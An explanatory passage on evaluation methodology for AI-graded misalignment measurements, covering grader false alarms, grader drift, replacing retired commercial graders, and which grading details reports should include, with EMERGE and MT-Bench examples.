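If the true misalignment rate rises from 10% to 30%, the change on this measure is 0.22. A strict grader that catches every misaligned answer but also flags 20% of the acceptable ones reports rates of 28% and 44%. Its change is still 0.22, because the false alarms cancel out. A lenient grader that misses 20% of the misaligned answers but raises no false alarms reports 8% and 24%, a change of 0.17. The method therefore corrects for false alarms but not for missed misaligned answers, and it assumes that each grader's error rates stay the same after training.

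In EMERGE, the two graders ranked all eight models in the same order. Their results for any one model differed by at most 0.028, on a measure where the models ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two graders a team uses.

### Keeping a grader fixed

A team can keep an open-weight grader unchanged by saving a copy of the model and the software that runs it. With a commercial grader, the team should request a dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, but the grades may still change. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, had a Gemini grader rescore 150 answers a day after it first graded them. The grader moved 24 of the 75 answers it had labeled "endorse" to other categories and moved none into "endorse". The researchers then turned off automatic updates to the software they used to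 reach Gemini and rescored comparisons that included grades from both before and after an update.

Regularly rescoring a stored set of answers can reveal such changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used this method to tell whether a score fell because the product got worse or because its grader changed. The stored answers and their human labels never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li secretly replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

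A team that checks continuously needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The team can instead schedule a small number of checks in advance.

A grader that stays fixed can still become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most models fine-tuned for grading had difficulty with answers from newer models. A team should therefore collect new human labels when the evaluated models change substantially.

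### Replacing a retired grader

Commercial graders can become unavailable quickly. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, about two months after EMERGE's publication. On the same day, it plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which many of the earlier misalignment studies used as graders. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all three, but EMERGE's scoring method needs the probabilities of the grader's possible scores. Domingues and colleagues rejected every newer OpenAI model on their list of candidates, which did not include GPT-6 Luna, because none provided enough of these probabilities.

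The team should start the replacement while the old grader still works:

1. Select stored answers from every evaluated model, including weak, average and excellent ones. Keep the grading instructions the same.
2. Score the answers with both graders, and score some of them twice with each grader to measure chance variation.
3. Check that the new grader still separates good answers from bad ones.
4. For each evaluated model, subtract the old grader's average from the new one's, and calculate a confidence interval for the shift.
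5. If the shifts are nearly equal, use their average to link the old and new scores. If they differ, rescore all the stored answers with the new grader.
6. Publish both sets of scores for the shared answers, and mark the date of the change as a break in the series.

The MT-Bench scores show why the fourth step needs a separate figure for each model. The table shows how many points the scores shift if a team replaces the Gemini grader.

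| Evaluated model | Claude as new grader | GPT as new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −1.20 | −1.68 |
| GPT | −1.22 | −1.04 |
| Claude | −1.10 | −1.71 |
| Llama | −1.32 | −1.68 |
| Qwen | −1.17 | −1.07 |
| Average | −1.20 | −1.44 |

If Claude replaces the old grader, subtracting 1.20 from each old score gives a result within 0.12 points of the new score. If GPT replaces it, a single correction of 1.44 is off by up to 0.40 points. Even switching to Claude reverses the order of the GPT and Claude models, because the old grader scored them only 0.09 points apart.

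The number of answers to store depends on the precision the team needs. If the difference between the two graders' scores for an answer has a standard deviation of one point, 100 answers from a model give a margin of error of about ±0.2 points for the shift in its average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a cheaper check of about 200 calls that identifies what kind of change has occurred, and suggests storing at least 24 answers.

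The first check is whether a new grader still gives different scores to different work, because no correction can repair a loss of separation. When the researchers replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2, the new grader gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The paper recommends against using a new grader if more than half of its scores are the same.

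The stored answers should also resemble the ones the grader will score in practice. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals, but by 0.73 on a larger and more ordinary set. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed the selection cutoff in 12.5% of the selected cases and 33% of the larger set. A correction based on the 48 proposals reduced the 33% to 19%, which is still too high to treat the two graders' individual decisions as interchangeable.

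If the old grader is gone and never scored the shared answers, the team can't estimate the shift in scores. It can still rescore the stored answers with the new grader and start a new series. DeepResearch Bench's separate leaderboards are a good example of how to publish the results.

### What to report

A report should give readers enough information to repeat the grading and judge how much the score depends on the grader. The table below lists eight items to include, using EMERGE's result for Ministral 3 14B as an example. That model's overall change was 0.565, the largest of the eight models.

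| Item | Example from EMERGE |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in 16-bit precision (bfloat16), and GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service |
| Full instructions | A separate rubric for each behavior, plus one for coherence, with complete example prompts in the paper |
| Settings | The grader replies with a number or "REFUSAL", and the score is a probability-weighted average of the possible numbers |
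| Parser | Reads the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply, and counts a refusal if "REFUSAL" is more likely than all the numbers together |
| Threshold | Coherence above 50 and a behavior score below 30, with other cutoffs also tested |
| Unparsed answers | Excluded and reported separately if valid replies have less than a 25% probability in total |
| Human agreement | Average kappa of 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini, with one human annotator |
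| Range across graders | 0.551 with Llama and 0.579 with GPT-4.1 mini |

The last item adds information that an ordinary confidence interval does not include. The published 95% interval for Ministral's result, 0.560 to 0.569, covers uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of grader, and both graders' individual results fall outside it.

The rule for handling unparsed answers can also make a result hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate their verdicts on LLMBar, and the final verdicts were up to 31.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the first round. But their software had replaced first-round verdicts it couldn't parse with "A" without recording how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

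Six of the eight items cost almost nothing, because the team only has to record what it did. Even a team with a very small budget should publish the grader's exact version, the full instructions, the threshold and the number of unparsed answers, and save every answer along with the grader's raw output. Other researchers can then apply a new grader or threshold without running the evaluated models again.

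A team whose main claim is that one model is better than another should spend any remaining money on a second grader. Rescoring 100 answers from each of the two closest models takes 200 calls, which would cost roughly 31 cents at the price Li reports for short answers (about $0.0016 per call). Long answers and graders that reason at length cost more. If the second grader reverses the order, the team should report that its test cannot show which of the two models is better.

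Human labels matter more if the main claim is an absolute rate, such as the share of harmful answers. Two graders that both produce a rate of 5% may be missing the same harmful answers, and only human labels can reveal that.
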